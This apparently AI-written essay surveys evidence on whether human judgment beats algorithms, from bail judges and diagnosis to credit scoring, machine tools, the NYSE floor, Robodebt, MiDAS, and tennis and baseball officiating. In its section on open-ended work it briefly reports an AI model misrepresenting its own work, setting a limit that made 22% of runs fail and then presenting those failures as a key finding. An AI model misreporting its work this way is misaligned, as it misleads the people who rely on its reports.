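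The New York study compares an algorithm with judges working alone. Most courts that use such tools let judges override the algorithm's recommendation, so the quality of those overrides is what matters. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) measures it in a large mid-Atlantic city where judges often overrode a long-standing risk score.

They compared each judge with the algorithm set to release the same share of defendants. A judge who overrides the algorithm only because she wants to release more people will match it in this comparison. One who overrides it because she thinks she can tell who is dangerous will do better than the algorithm if she is right and worse if she is wrong. To estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released, they again relied on the near-random assignment of cases to judges. Some judges release almost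 everyone below a given risk score, and the trend across judges gives an estimate of what would happen if all of those defendants were released.

On average, judges' overrides of the algorithm raised misconduct (missing court or being arrested again) by 2.4 percentage points, or 15% of the average rate. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen at random.

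The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants with similar records on file, but they differed in their use of information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money troubles, whereas the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

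Some people can recognise when a case is an exception that the machine gets wrong, so an obvious policy would be to let only them override it. But the strong judges were similar to the weak ones in age, politics and years of experience, although far fewer had worked in law enforcement. A court would therefore have to identify them by their record. With misconduct at about 16%, the sampling error for a judge with $n$ released defendants is $\sqrt{0.16 \times 0.84/n}$, and $n$ has to be about 930 for twice that error to fall to 2.4 percentage points. A busy bail judge can reach that number, but a loan officer who decides on a few dozen bakers a year never will.

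Most evidence from other fields is similar. Angelova and colleagues cite research that found that hiring managers who often overrode a test made worse hires, and that most of doctors' departures from guidelines for an irregular heartbeat had no measurable justification. An exception is a finding that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less than other patients do, possibly because they know more.

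However, an override rate is an imperfect measure of a judge's independent opinion. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* used a natural experiment in which bail judges saw a recommendation in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. Albright attributes this to the recommendation changing the consequences of a decision for the judge. A release that goes badly is presumably easier to defend if the algorithm suggested it.

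### Why a team can do worse than its better member

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone by 0.23. This is surprising because a person advised by a machine could match it by always accepting its advice.

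For yes-or-no questions, the reason is simple arithmetic. Let $A_M$ be the machine's accuracy, $o$ the share of cases in which the person overrides it, and $h$ the share of those overrides that are right. The team's accuracy is

$$A_T = A_M + o\,(2h - 1).$$

Overrides help only if more than half of them are right. In one of the experiments, which asked people to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. Someone who overrode the AI in a fifth of cases, and was right in 40% of those, would cause the drop from 73% to 69%. Even a careful person could do this by being slightly too confident about which of the AI's answers are wrong.

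Teams did gain where people were the better partner. In an experiment on identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the team 90%. If their mistakes were independent, at least one of them would have been right about 95% of the time, so the team would have captured most of the available gain. Across the whole set, teams beat the better partner by 0.46 standard deviations when people were stronger alone, and fell short by 0.54 when the AI was. This pattern weakens the accuracy argument for keeping people involved, because as machines improve, tasks move into the group where the AI is stronger alone.

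I would not lean on the exact sizes.

Margondai and colleagues point out that most of the experiments predate modern language models, many used simple classifiers, and the results vary greatly between experiments. Only about a tenth of the comparisons involved creating something, such as a text or an image, and the teams did better in those than in decision tasks.

### How long the human contribution lasted in chess

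IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but people remained useful in chess for years afterwards. In 2005, an online "freestyle" tournament let entrants use any mix of people and computers. Two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won it, beating grandmasters who also used them. Their skill was knowing which program to trust in which kind of position. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a good process could beat both a strong computer and a strong player with a worse process.

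That skill lost its value as the programs stopped having weak positions. Under the Elo rating system used in chess, a player rated $d$ points below an opponent should expect to score

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{d/400}}$$

points per game. The best programs now have ratings at least 600 points above the best person's, although the two groups rarely meet and the scales don't match exactly. At 600 points, the expected score is about 0.03. Somebody that far behind who changes one of the program's moves is nearly always making a mistake. Correspondence chess still lets players consult programs, and its top events now end almost entirely in draws.

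Chess doesn't show what will happen in every profession, because everything relevant is on the board and the rules settle who has won. People used to contribute by making better use of information the machine also had, but they no longer do. The best bail judges, by contrast, contributed facts the algorithm lacked. Their advantage could last longer, though it too would shrink if the court began recording defendants' mental health and finances.

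### Medicine since 2025

The team problem had already appeared in diagnosis. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors difficult written cases. Doctors who could consult GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, scored 76%, compared with 74% for those who could not. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who worked without it.

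The gap was wider with patients than with doctors. Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave 1,298 members of the British public short medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong. The language models identified a relevant condition in 95% of cases when they received the scenario directly. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than a control group who used whatever sources they liked. Users left out important details and often didn't adopt the model's correct suggestions. Part of a doctor's skill is getting the relevant facts out of a patient, and a test that supplies those facts in writing doesn't measure that skill.

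The same caution applies to the largest reported lead over doctors. Margondai and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which an AI system correctly diagnosed 80% to 85.5% of 304 published cases, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. The cases were extreme, the physicians were generalists who could not search the literature or ask a colleague, and the company that built the system ran the study.

The evidence from breast screening is better because it comes from a randomized trial with real patients. In Sweden's MASAI trial, software scored the mammograms of half of the more than 105,000 women. One radiologist read the low-risk scans and two read the high-risk ones, whereas two radiologists read every scan in the control group. Hernström and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025 that screening with the software found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. Some cancers found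 by screening would never have caused harm, so finding more of them doesn't by itself show a benefit. But Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in 2026 that cancers appearing between screenings, which had been missed or grew quickly, were no more common with the software (1.55 per thousand women against 1.76).

The software in this trial replaced many second readings, but radiologists still decided whether to call a woman back. It also avoided much of the override problem because it mainly directed the radiologists' attention to particular scans. The trial did not test the software alone, so it doesn't show how much the remaining radiologists added.

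Human performance in these comparisons may also change. Margondai and colleagues discuss an observational study of experienced endoscopists, who look for growths called adenomas in the bowel. After AI assistance became routine, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI, down from 28.4%. If the drop reflects lost skill, the AI would look better by comparison without having improved. Critics replied that the patients differed before and after, that the study included only 19 endoscopists, and that other measures of detection didn't fall significantly.

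### Open-ended work

Bail, screening and chess all have an outcome that somebody can eventually check. Much professional judgment doesn't, and here the machines' record is weaker.

Better models help people a great deal on tasks where a program can score the result. METR's pilot experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigned participants one of two Anthropic models and gave them eight hours to make a piece of AI training code run faster. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The comparison doesn't show how much the participants added to what the models could do alone.

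Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on its own staff's work, from designing graphics to planning experiments. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the two leading models each met 65% of the requirements Epoch sets for an employee. The models did better on coding and data analysis than on open-ended work. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of its runs could not return an answer, then presented the failures as a key finding about the models under test.

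A month later, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra still averaged 65%, while Anthropic's Fable 5.2 reached 82%, though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. The models tended to stop at their first attempt and had trouble identifying the important findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, similarly complains, based on use, that the model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted.

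Models failed every task partly because of how Epoch chooses its tasks. Hong and colleagues dropped a simple chart-making task in October because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If researchers remove each task that a model masters, models will always fail the tasks that remain. And 82% may be worth a lot to an employer who has someone to fix the rest.

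Choices about which research to pursue are even harder to score. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Wang reran the test in November for *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026), and two newer models scored near chance and one below it. With only 92 pairs, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so the rerun is poor evidence that models are getting worse, but it suggests that their rapid gains in mathematics and coding haven't carried over to this kind of choice.

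### When people disagree about the goal

In TASTE, "right" means agreeing with experts, and people do so only about three-quarters of the time. Some of that disagreement is error, but some may be a real difference over what research is for, in which case scores can't be used to determine which side is mistaken.

Even in the bail studies, somebody has to set the goal. Kleinberg and colleagues stress that an algorithm's value depends on specifying the payoffs correctly. In their simulation, a city could use the algorithm to cut missed court dates by 25% or the number of people in jail by 42%, or choose some mixture of the two. Either would improve on what the judges did, but the algorithm only makes predictions, and choosing between the two goals requires judgment in the sense used earlier.

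Angelova and colleagues could call an override a mistake because the law in the city they studied allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. They checked that their results held for several definitions of misconduct, including one weighted by its cost to society. But a judge who releases a single father so that his children don't go into care may knowingly accept a higher risk, and in the study's data that decision looks the same as a bad prediction. A lower misconduct rate doesn't show whether the law should allow her to make it.

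Accuracy can also conflict with fairness in a way that no better algorithm removes. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, starts from an identity that links a group's rate of misconduct, $p$, to the errors of any yes-or-no prediction:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR}).$$

Suppose an algorithm predicts who will offend in two groups. In both, 60% of the people it flags as risky really would offend, so a flag means the same thing in each group, and it misses 30% of those who would offend. If 30% of the first group would offend, the algorithm flags 20% of that group's harmless members. If 50% of the second group would offend, it flags 47% of that group's harmless members. Unless its predictions are perfect, making those two rates equal means letting the groups differ in how often a flag is correct or in the share of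 offenders missed. A judge faces the same constraint, so this is no argument for keeping judges. A court has to choose which kind of equality matters more before it can say whether the judge or the algorithm decided better.

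## What drove the displacement of human judgment in earlier automation?

Meehl's 1954 review gave American lenders a reason to use formulas, but most took decades to do so. Some public agencies later installed systems that were wrong far more often than they were right. Accuracy is therefore only one reason decisions move to machines. Cost, speed, the law and managers' wish to control their workers have also mattered, to different degrees in consumer lending, machine shops, stock trading and the recovery of welfare debts.

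### Consumer credit

In the mid-twentieth century, an American who wanted a loan had to persuade a loan officer, who relied on an application form, a local credit bureau's report and often an interview. Lenders began to use credit scores widely in the late 1970s. By the late 1980s, a lender could buy a ready-made score for most adults from a national credit bureau.

Credit scores picked borrowers better than loan officers did. The clearest evidence in the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) is a controlled experiment at a large credit card issuer. Scoring approved 15% more applicants than the issuer's staff did, and the default rate over two years was 11% lower. If the staff had approved 1,000 people and 50 had defaulted, scoring would have approved 1,150, of whom about 51 would have defaulted.

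Scoring also saved money and time. The Federal Reserve cites estimates that automated underwriting cut the cost of originating a mortgage by as much as half, or roughly $1,500, and shortened the wait for a decision from weeks to minutes. Einav, Jenkins and Levin (2013), in *The impact of credit scoring on consumer lending*, found that scoring raised a large car-loan company's profit by about $1,000 a loan. About half of the gain came from screening out risky borrowers and the rest from offering safer ones larger loans. Profits also became more even across dealerships, which suggests that scoring helped most where local staff had been judging borrowers badly.

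This evidence has gaps. Lenders kept most of their results private, and some of the published figures come from Fair Isaac, a company that sells scores. The studies that the Federal Reserve reviewed compared officers alone with scores alone, so they can't show how well officers would have done if they had seen the scores.

Anti-discrimination law gave lenders a further reason to switch to credit scoring. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 banned lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status, and Congress added race, religion, age and other grounds in 1976. The rules under the Act let lenders use an applicant's age more freely in a statistically sound scoring system than in a loan officer's judgment. Lenders that used scores could also show a regulator every factor and its weight, while a lender that relied on 200 loan officers had to supervise all of them and could still miss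 favouritism by one.

A consistent rule can still disadvantage a group if its factors are correlated with race or sex. The Federal Reserve tested three scoring models on the records of 301,536 people and, according to the Daily Herald, concluded that the models were not biased against any demographic group. But scoring didn't necessarily close the gaps in access to credit. Between 1983 and 2004, the share of families with a general-purpose credit card rose by at least 25 percentage points in every racial and ethnic group that the Federal Reserve examined. After adjusting for income, age and marital status, however, its economists found that many of the gaps between groups had changed little or widened. Banks were also expanding for other reasons, including cheaper computing and looser limits on interest rates, so nobody can say how much of the growth in lending came from scoring.

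In mortgages, the buyers of loans had as much influence as the lenders. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that Congress created to buy mortgages from lenders, urged lenders in 1995 to use credit scores, and both introduced their own underwriting software. Freddie Mac had found that, for a group of loans it had bought, credit scores predicted defaults better than human underwriters did. Its software also approved more applications than underwriters who assessed the same loans by hand. A bank that planned to sell its mortgages had to satisfy these buyers, even if its own loan officers disagreed with them.

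Bhidé (2017) argues that lenders can sell loans on a large scale more easily if they limit the information their staff use. Suppose the baker applies for a mortgage and the officer knows that the roadworks outside her shop have ended. That knowledge helps the bank choose well, but an investor who buys the loan cannot check it. Investors may also suspect that officers keep the loans they trust and sell the ones they doubt. A score that anyone can verify removes that suspicion. Lenders that sell their loans can therefore have reason to use a score even when the officer knows something useful that it leaves out.

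People at the bank still chose the cut-off and the data, and officers still handled applications that the software referred to them. The Federal Reserve notes that human assessment may work better for borrowers who differ greatly from those in the historical records. The baker fits that description quite well. Officers also continued to decide small business loans for longer than they did credit card applications.

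### Machine tools

A machine tool, such as a lathe or a milling machine, cuts metal into parts. Before automation, a skilled machinist read the blueprint and decided the order of the cuts, how fast the tool turned and how fast the metal moved past it. Machinists could also hold back their output, partly to protect their piece rates. Managers had been trying to stop this since the nineteenth century.

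After the Second World War, engineers found two ways to automate machine tools. In record-playback, which General Electric (GE) demonstrated in 1947, a machinist made the first part while a tape recorded the machine's movements. The machine then replayed the tape to make copies. In numerical control, a programmer in an office worked out the tool's path mathematically from the blueprint and put it on tape as coded instructions. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology demonstrated the first numerically controlled machine in 1952, under a contract that began with the US Air Force.

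Industry adopted numerical control and dropped record-playback, a choice the historian David Noble attributed more to power than to engineering. In *Social Choice in Machine Design* (1979), he counted at least $62 million of military spending on numerical control between 1949 and 1959. The Air Force also agreed to pay for more than 100 numerically controlled machines in its contractors' factories when only one complete machine existed. Toolmakers competed to meet its specifications and had little reason to design machines that small workshops could afford.

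Noble also argued that managers wanted to take control of the work from machinists. GE started its automation project soon after a bitter 1946 strike led by machinists. For *Forces of Production* (Noble, 2011), first published in 1984, Noble interviewed the engineers who had worked on both systems. One recalled that record-playback left the speeds, the number of cuts and the output to the machinist, whereas with numerical control "there is a shift of control to management". When Noble asked two managers in Connecticut why their machinists didn't write the programs, they said the work was too difficult. Noble pointed out that the machinists already adjusted speeds on ordinary machines and could read the coded tapes, and the managers then admitted that they didn't want the machinists to write the programs.

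The Air Force did have a technical reason for its choice. It needed aircraft parts that a machine could cut only by moving along four or five axes at once, and Noble concedes that record-playback could not make them. Even with simpler parts, the motors introduced small errors during both recording and replay, and GE's engineers at first struggled to stop and restart a recording without losing synchronisation. Numerical control also promised bigger savings on the templates and fixtures that factories had to make and store for each part.

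Noble replies that more than 90% of metalworking was within a machinist's abilities. The engineers also had ideas for fixing many of the faults but ran out of money to try them. GE marketed record-playback to companies that built machine tools rather than to the workshops that used them, so the most likely customers never saw it. These are good reasons to think the system didn't get a fair trial, but they don't show that it would have succeeded if it had.

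Later events in Japan are harder for Noble to explain. Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith (2022), in *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing*, agree that the Air Force's demands made the early American machines too expensive for most firms. In the late 1960s, Japanese toolmakers, with government support, developed cheaper, less precise machines for ordinary manufacturers. By 1981 they had more than 60% of the world market for computerized lathes. They chose numerical control even though they were not designing for the US Air Force. But the technology had already received two decades of investment, so their choice doesn't show which system would have won from an equal start.

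The machines did eventually raise productivity. Boustan and colleagues measured how heavily each American metalworking industry relied in 1958 on the types of tool that later became computerized. A 10-point increase in this exposure was associated with about 9% more output per worker and about 11% fewer production workers. The job losses fell mainly on workers who didn't belong to a union. The comparison covers only seven broad industries, but the results held when they allowed for import competition.

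Numerical control didn't always take decisions away from machinists. In a 1984 exchange in The New York Review of Books, B. Kuttner, the president of a tool-and-die company, objected that small workshops owned about 90% of the machines and kept experienced machinists in charge of them. The journalist James Fallows replied that plants with more than 100 workers had 60% of the machines, so Kuttner was probably wrong about who owned them. But Kuttner had a point about how small workshops used them. *New Process Technology, Job Design, and Work Organization* (Kelley, 1990) analysed a national survey of production managers from 1986 and 1987 and found that small plants in small firms gave machinists the most opportunity to write programs. The technology and the type of product did not by themselves determine whether machinists did so. An expert quoted in Cutting Tool Engineering's *Human Touch*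 later estimated that 60% of shops with computerized machines wrote their programs at the machine.

So the same technology left judgment with the machinist in one shop and moved it to an office in another. This weakens the claim that the design itself took control from machinists, but it fits Noble's more general view that the effects of a technology depend on who has power in the workplace.

### The New York Stock Exchange floor

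For most of the exchange's history, people on its trading floor decided how to carry out an order. A broker with a million shares to sell chose when to reveal the order and to whom. A specialist ran the auction in each stock and set the prices at which others could trade. Software that matches orders by price and time gradually took over most of this work.

Speed and competition drove much of the displacement, and regulation contributed. In 2005, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a rule that stopped markets from ignoring a better price elsewhere, but only if a trader could get that price immediately and automatically. The rule did not protect prices that depended on a person on the trading floor. The New York Stock Exchange expanded automatic trading over the next two years. In 2010, the SEC reported that the exchange's average time to fill a small order had fallen from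 10.1 seconds in January 2005 to 0.7 seconds in October 2009. Over the same period, the exchange's share of trading in its own listed stocks fell from 79% to 25% as electronic rivals took its business.

Some earlier evidence suggested that floor brokers got better prices than machines. *The Economic Value of a Trading Floor* (Handa, 2004) compared the two on the American Stock Exchange, using a measure of trading cost that accounts for later price movements. Automated trades cost 0.0443% of their value, while floor trades gained 0.0306%, which on a $100,000 order is a cost of about $44 compared with a gain of about $31. A good broker waits for a favourable moment and then trades quickly. But clients chose which orders to give to brokers, so part of the gap may come from differences between the orders.

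The pandemic provided a better test. On March 23, 2020, the New York Stock Exchange closed its floor because of COVID-19 and continued trading electronically. Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch (2025), in *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, compared stocks that lost their floor traders with control stocks. Share prices were swinging wildly that month, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have blamed the closure for the effects of the pandemic. The researchers used a difference-in-differences design, which subtracts the change in the control stocks:

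$$\text{effect} = (T_{\text{after}} - T_{\text{before}}) - (C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}}).$$

Here $T$ is the average outcome for the stocks that lost the floor and $C$ is the average for the controls. Suppose the spread, the gap between the best buying and selling prices, rose from 5 to 9 cents in the first group and from 5 to 8 cents in the second. The estimated effect of the closure would be 1 cent, and the other 3 cents would be attributed to the general turmoil. This estimate is valid only if the pandemic would have affected both groups equally without the closure.

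Brogaard and colleagues found that spreads widened and pricing errors grew when the floor closed. A pricing error is a temporary gap between a stock's market price and its estimated value given the available information. These errors increased by 2% to 6%, according to the University at Buffalo's *Not so fast, robots*. The exchange later reopened parts of the floor in two stages. By comparing the stages, the researchers inferred that people who meet in person share useful information that algorithms lack. Roesch adds that clients can give a broker some discretion in handling an order.

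Floor traders were therefore still improving prices long after software had taken over most trading. But the effect was small, and the study measures what they added to an electronic market, not what would happen if people replaced the machines. The closure was also sudden, which may exaggerate the loss because brokers and their clients had no time to find another way to share information. A permanent closure could do less harm once they adjusted, or more if the brokers' contacts gradually disappeared.

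Even if the floor is worth its cost to the market as a whole, traders may not support it. More accurate prices help everybody who buys or sells the stock, including people who never use a broker. A fund that sends its order to a computer gets the speed for itself and bears only a small part of any decline in price accuracy. This is a mild version of the externality that arises when a bank drops its reviewers.

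### Benefit debts in Australia and Michigan

Australian officials used to look into cases where a benefit recipient's reported income differed from tax records. From July 2015, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt, software did most of this work by spreading a person's income from the tax records evenly over a period and comparing the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight.

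Suppose a student earns A$26,000 in the first half of a year and then loses her job. She claims benefits for the 13 fortnights of the second half and correctly reports that she earned nothing in them. Averaging her income over the year's 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 for each, so she appears to have failed to report A$13,000. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns, she appears to owe A$6,500. The department then asked people in her position to explain the difference. If they didn't, it recorded a debt, which it could recover from their later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts.

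The government had no legal basis for debts that rested on averaging alone. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Federal Court of Australia, 2026), Justice Beach put the unlawful claims at A$1.763 billion or more, against about 433,000 people. The government collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, or nearly A$2,000 each. Some of these people did owe money, but averaging could not show which ones. When officials recalculated the debts from actual earnings, some were at least as large as the sums already collected.

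Expected savings were the main reason for the scheme. The government forecast that a package of measures, of which Robodebt was the largest, would save A$1.7 billion over five years. Its own lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet didn't mention averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would stay the same. Tribunals then rejected averaging in many cases, but the government continued the scheme until November 2019.

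The government paid about A$112 million under a first settlement in 2021. A royal commission later uncovered evidence of what officials had known, and in June 2026 the court approved a further settlement of up to A$548.5 million. Of this, A$475 million is for compensation. After A$35 million goes to the company that funded the case and some smaller deductions are made, about 125,000 registered claimants will share the rest, an average of roughly A$3,500 each. The administrator expects to pay the last individually assessed claims in July 2028, 13 years after the scheme began. The New Daily (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, well above the savings it had forecast.

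Michigan made a similar mistake with unemployment benefits. Its unemployment agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, after the financial crisis, according to the University of Michigan (2024). In October 2013, the agency began using MiDAS, a $47 million system that compared records, decided whether claimants had committed fraud and imposed penalties. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused* (2024) reports that the state later admitted it had failed to have a person check the computer's conclusions.

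The 93% error rate often given for MiDAS applies only to fraud findings that no person reviewed, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. By the time of that report, the state had confirmed that more than 20,000 of about 50,000 fraud findings were false, and it was still checking others. If most of the confirmed errors came from unreviewed findings, MiDAS decided roughly 22,000 cases without human review. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) gives a separate figure of 92% for appeals, where officials upheld only 8% of the findings. Innocent people are probably more likely to appeal, so that figure may be too high for the system as a whole. But the state auditor found that the agency had failed to notify many people properly, and some of them missed the deadline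 to appeal.

The state settled a lawsuit that the United Auto Workers union had backed (Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims*, 2017), and the agency agreed to reverse false findings and refund money. In January 2024, a judge approved a $20 million settlement in a second case. According to the AI Incident Database, about 8,100 people were eligible claimants, out of about 40,000 whom the state acknowledged the system had accused. The settlement averages about $2,500 per eligible claimant before legal fees.

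Neither agency published an error rate for the caseworkers it replaced, so nobody can measure exactly how far accuracy fell. But it is hard to believe caseworkers were wrong nine times out of ten. At both agencies, almost no human judgment remained until an accused person complained. That person then had to find old payslips or persuade a tribunal, work the agency had previously paid its staff to do.

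### Which cases fit the efficiency account?

On the efficiency account, organisations hand decisions to machines when that lowers the total cost of deciding, including the cost of mistakes.

| Case | Who decided before | What replaced them | Main causes | What people still decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer credit | Loan officers | Scores and cut-offs | Accuracy, cost and speed, reinforced by law and by the buyers of loans | Cut-offs and unusual applications |
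| Machine tools | Machinists | Programs on tape | Military demand and managers' wish for control; later, cost | How to cut each part, in an office or at the machine |
| Stock exchange floor | Brokers and specialists | Order-matching software | Speed, competition and regulation | How to handle large or difficult orders |
| Benefit debts | Caseworkers | Automated rules | Expected savings | Very little until someone appealed |

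Credit scoring fits this account best. Scores were cheaper than loan officers and made fewer mistakes, so lenders would probably have adopted them without pressure from Congress or Freddie Mac. The trading floor fits fairly well, because most traders valued faster execution more than slightly better prices.

The efficiency account fits machine tools only from the 1970s, when cheap computerized models arrived. Before that, the Air Force covered much of the cost, and a factory with a military contract had little reason to ask whether the machines were worth it. Managers' wish for control is harder to classify, because if machinists were holding back output, taking control from them also cut costs. Noble's evidence could then fit the efficiency account, but Noble rejects this reading because it would turn every conflict over power into a question of profit. One of Noble's examples does separate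 control from efficiency. A company let its machinists run their own section without foremen, which reduced scrap and staff turnover. Managers ended the experiment after a few years, and the company complained that the union wanted to extend it to other plants. A single case from a historian sympathetic to the union can't establish how common this was.

The reviewer threshold fits the benefit systems only if mistakes are measured by their effect on the agencies' budgets, leaving out the harm to the people accused. In that threshold, a firm loses $L$ whenever it misses an error. For these agencies, $L$ was negative, because a false debt that nobody contested counted as money recovered. A caseworker who corrected errors therefore reduced the agency's savings. Better software would not have fixed that incentive, which changed only when courts made the governments pay.

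A private lender can't ignore bad loans for that long, because it loses money when borrowers default. But it never finds out when it has refused someone who would have repaid, as the baker might have. Its records will show a low default rate whether or not it turned away hundreds of people like her.

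## Where have people kept or regained decisions, and why?

Australia gave up Robodebt because the scheme was unlawful and its calculations were wrong. People's reasons for keeping a decision are harder to explain when the machine works. Tennis and baseball both use Hawk-Eye's ball-tracking cameras, which can locate a ball more precisely than an official can. Most big tennis tournaments have replaced their line judges with the cameras. But Major League Baseball (MLB) tried full automation in the minor leagues, dropped it, and left umpires to call nearly every pitch.

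### Tennis

From 2006, players at some big tournaments could challenge a line judge's call, and a Hawk-Eye replay settled the challenge. Electronic line calling replaces line judges with a system that announces "out" as the ball lands. According to RNZ (2025), the men's tour first tried this in Milan in 2017, and more tournaments adopted it during the Covid-19 pandemic. The News International's *Wimbledon replaces line judges with electronic system* reports that in 2023 the ATP, which runs the men's tour, decided to use it at all its events from 2025 to "optimise accuracy and consistency".

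Wimbledon sets its own rules and could have kept its line judges. In *Wimbledon embraces live electronic line calling* (ATP Tour, 2024), the club's chief executive, Sally Bolton, says the technology had proved robust in tests and would give players the conditions they already had at other events. The second reason grows stronger with each tournament that switches, because players get less used to human judges and have to adjust when they meet them. *You still cannot be serious!* (Armstrong, 2025) reports that the system replaced all 300 line judges, with about 80 assistants on court to support it.

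Wimbledon's electronic line-calling system failed on Centre Court in its first year. An operator had mistakenly switched off the tracking on part of the court, so the system missed a ball that was clearly out. The club responded by removing the operators' ability to switch off the tracking by hand.

The French Open is the only Grand Slam tournament that still has line judges. It is played on clay, where the ball leaves a mark, so the umpire can easily check a line judge's call. The check isn't always right. In 2026, Casper Ruud was one point from taking the second set of a match when the umpire inspected a mark and ruled his opponent's shot in. The San Mateo Daily Journal reported that television tracking showed the ball out. Ruud went on to lose. The tournament's director, Amélie Mauresmo, says that electronic line calling is not fully reliable on clay and that she has no immediate plans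 to introduce it (Associated Press, *French Open chief Mauresmo backs human judgment after Ruud controversy*, 2026).

Reliability can't be the whole explanation, since the WTA, the women's tour, points out that the ATP requires electronic calling on clay too. The French federation also takes pride in its officials and runs a large system for training them. But it may not be able to keep its line judges. In LaPresse's *Tennis Roland Garros line judges to remain in place until 2026* (2025), the federation says it wants to keep them for as long as possible but that the players are "driving the train", and it imagines the players one day refusing to play without the machine.

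### Baseball

In baseball, when a batter doesn't swing at a pitch, the umpire decides whether it passed through the strike zone, an imaginary rectangle above home plate. Major League Baseball began testing automated calls in a low-level minor league in 2021 and extended them to all of Triple-A, the level just below the majors, in 2023 (MLB, 2025).

In early 2024, Triple-A baseball tested two ways of calling balls and strikes. In the first three games of each series, an automated system called every pitch. In the last three, a human umpire made the calls and players could challenge them. On June 25 the league switched to challenges for every game, according to the Associated Press' *MLB will test robot umpires at 13 spring training ballparks*. In a league poll that summer, 54% of Triple-A players and field staff preferred challenges, 38% wanted human umpires alone and 8% wanted full automation.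 Michigan Public's *MLB will allow players to challenge balls and strikes starting in 2026* (2025) quotes the baseball commissioner, Rob Manfred, as saying that this preference was a key factor in the league's choice. Manfred also wanted to preserve the umpire's role and the pace of the game.

A committee of six owners, four players and one umpire adopted MLB's challenge system for 2026. Each team starts a game with two challenges and loses one only when the umpire turns out to be right. Only the pitcher, catcher or batter can challenge, immediately and without help. MLB reported that 69% of surveyed fans preferred challenges to human umpires alone, but full automation wasn't one of the answer choices.

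Players made 10,557 challenges in the 2026 regular season, or 4.35 a game, and 5,686 of them (54%) overturned the call. Catchers won 59% of their challenges, batters 49% and pitchers 40%, according to the Associated Press's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026).

These figures imply that the machine changed about 2.3 calls a game. MLB's data from its 2025 spring trial imply about 158 called pitches a game, so roughly 98.5% of the umpires' calls stood. The tracking site UmpScorecards estimates that umpires have missed about 6% of called pitches in recent seasons. If that rate still holds, they make more than nine mistakes a game, and about three-quarters of those go uncorrected. The machine could correct nearly all of these errors, but baseball has chosen not to use it for most of them.

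The errors that survive tend to matter less, because challenges are scarce. Let $G$ be what a team gains if a call is reversed, $V$ the value of keeping the challenge for later, and $p$ the player's chance of being right. A challenge is worthwhile when

$$pG > (1-p)V, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{V}{G+V}.$$

If $G$ and $V$ are both worth a tenth of a run, the player should be at least 50% sure. If reversing the call is worth three-tenths of a run, 25% is enough. Players in the spring trial behaved roughly this way. On the first pitch to a batter, they challenged 1.9% of calls and won 57% of those challenges. With three balls and two strikes, when the next call ends the batter's turn, they challenged 6.9% and won 44%. In the 2026 playoffs, where more was at stake, teams also challenged more often, and batters won more of their challenges, according to Associated Press' *Hitters are winning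 more challenges in postseason, teams are challenging more overall* (2026). The formula doesn't predict the batters' higher success rate, but a season of practice might explain it.

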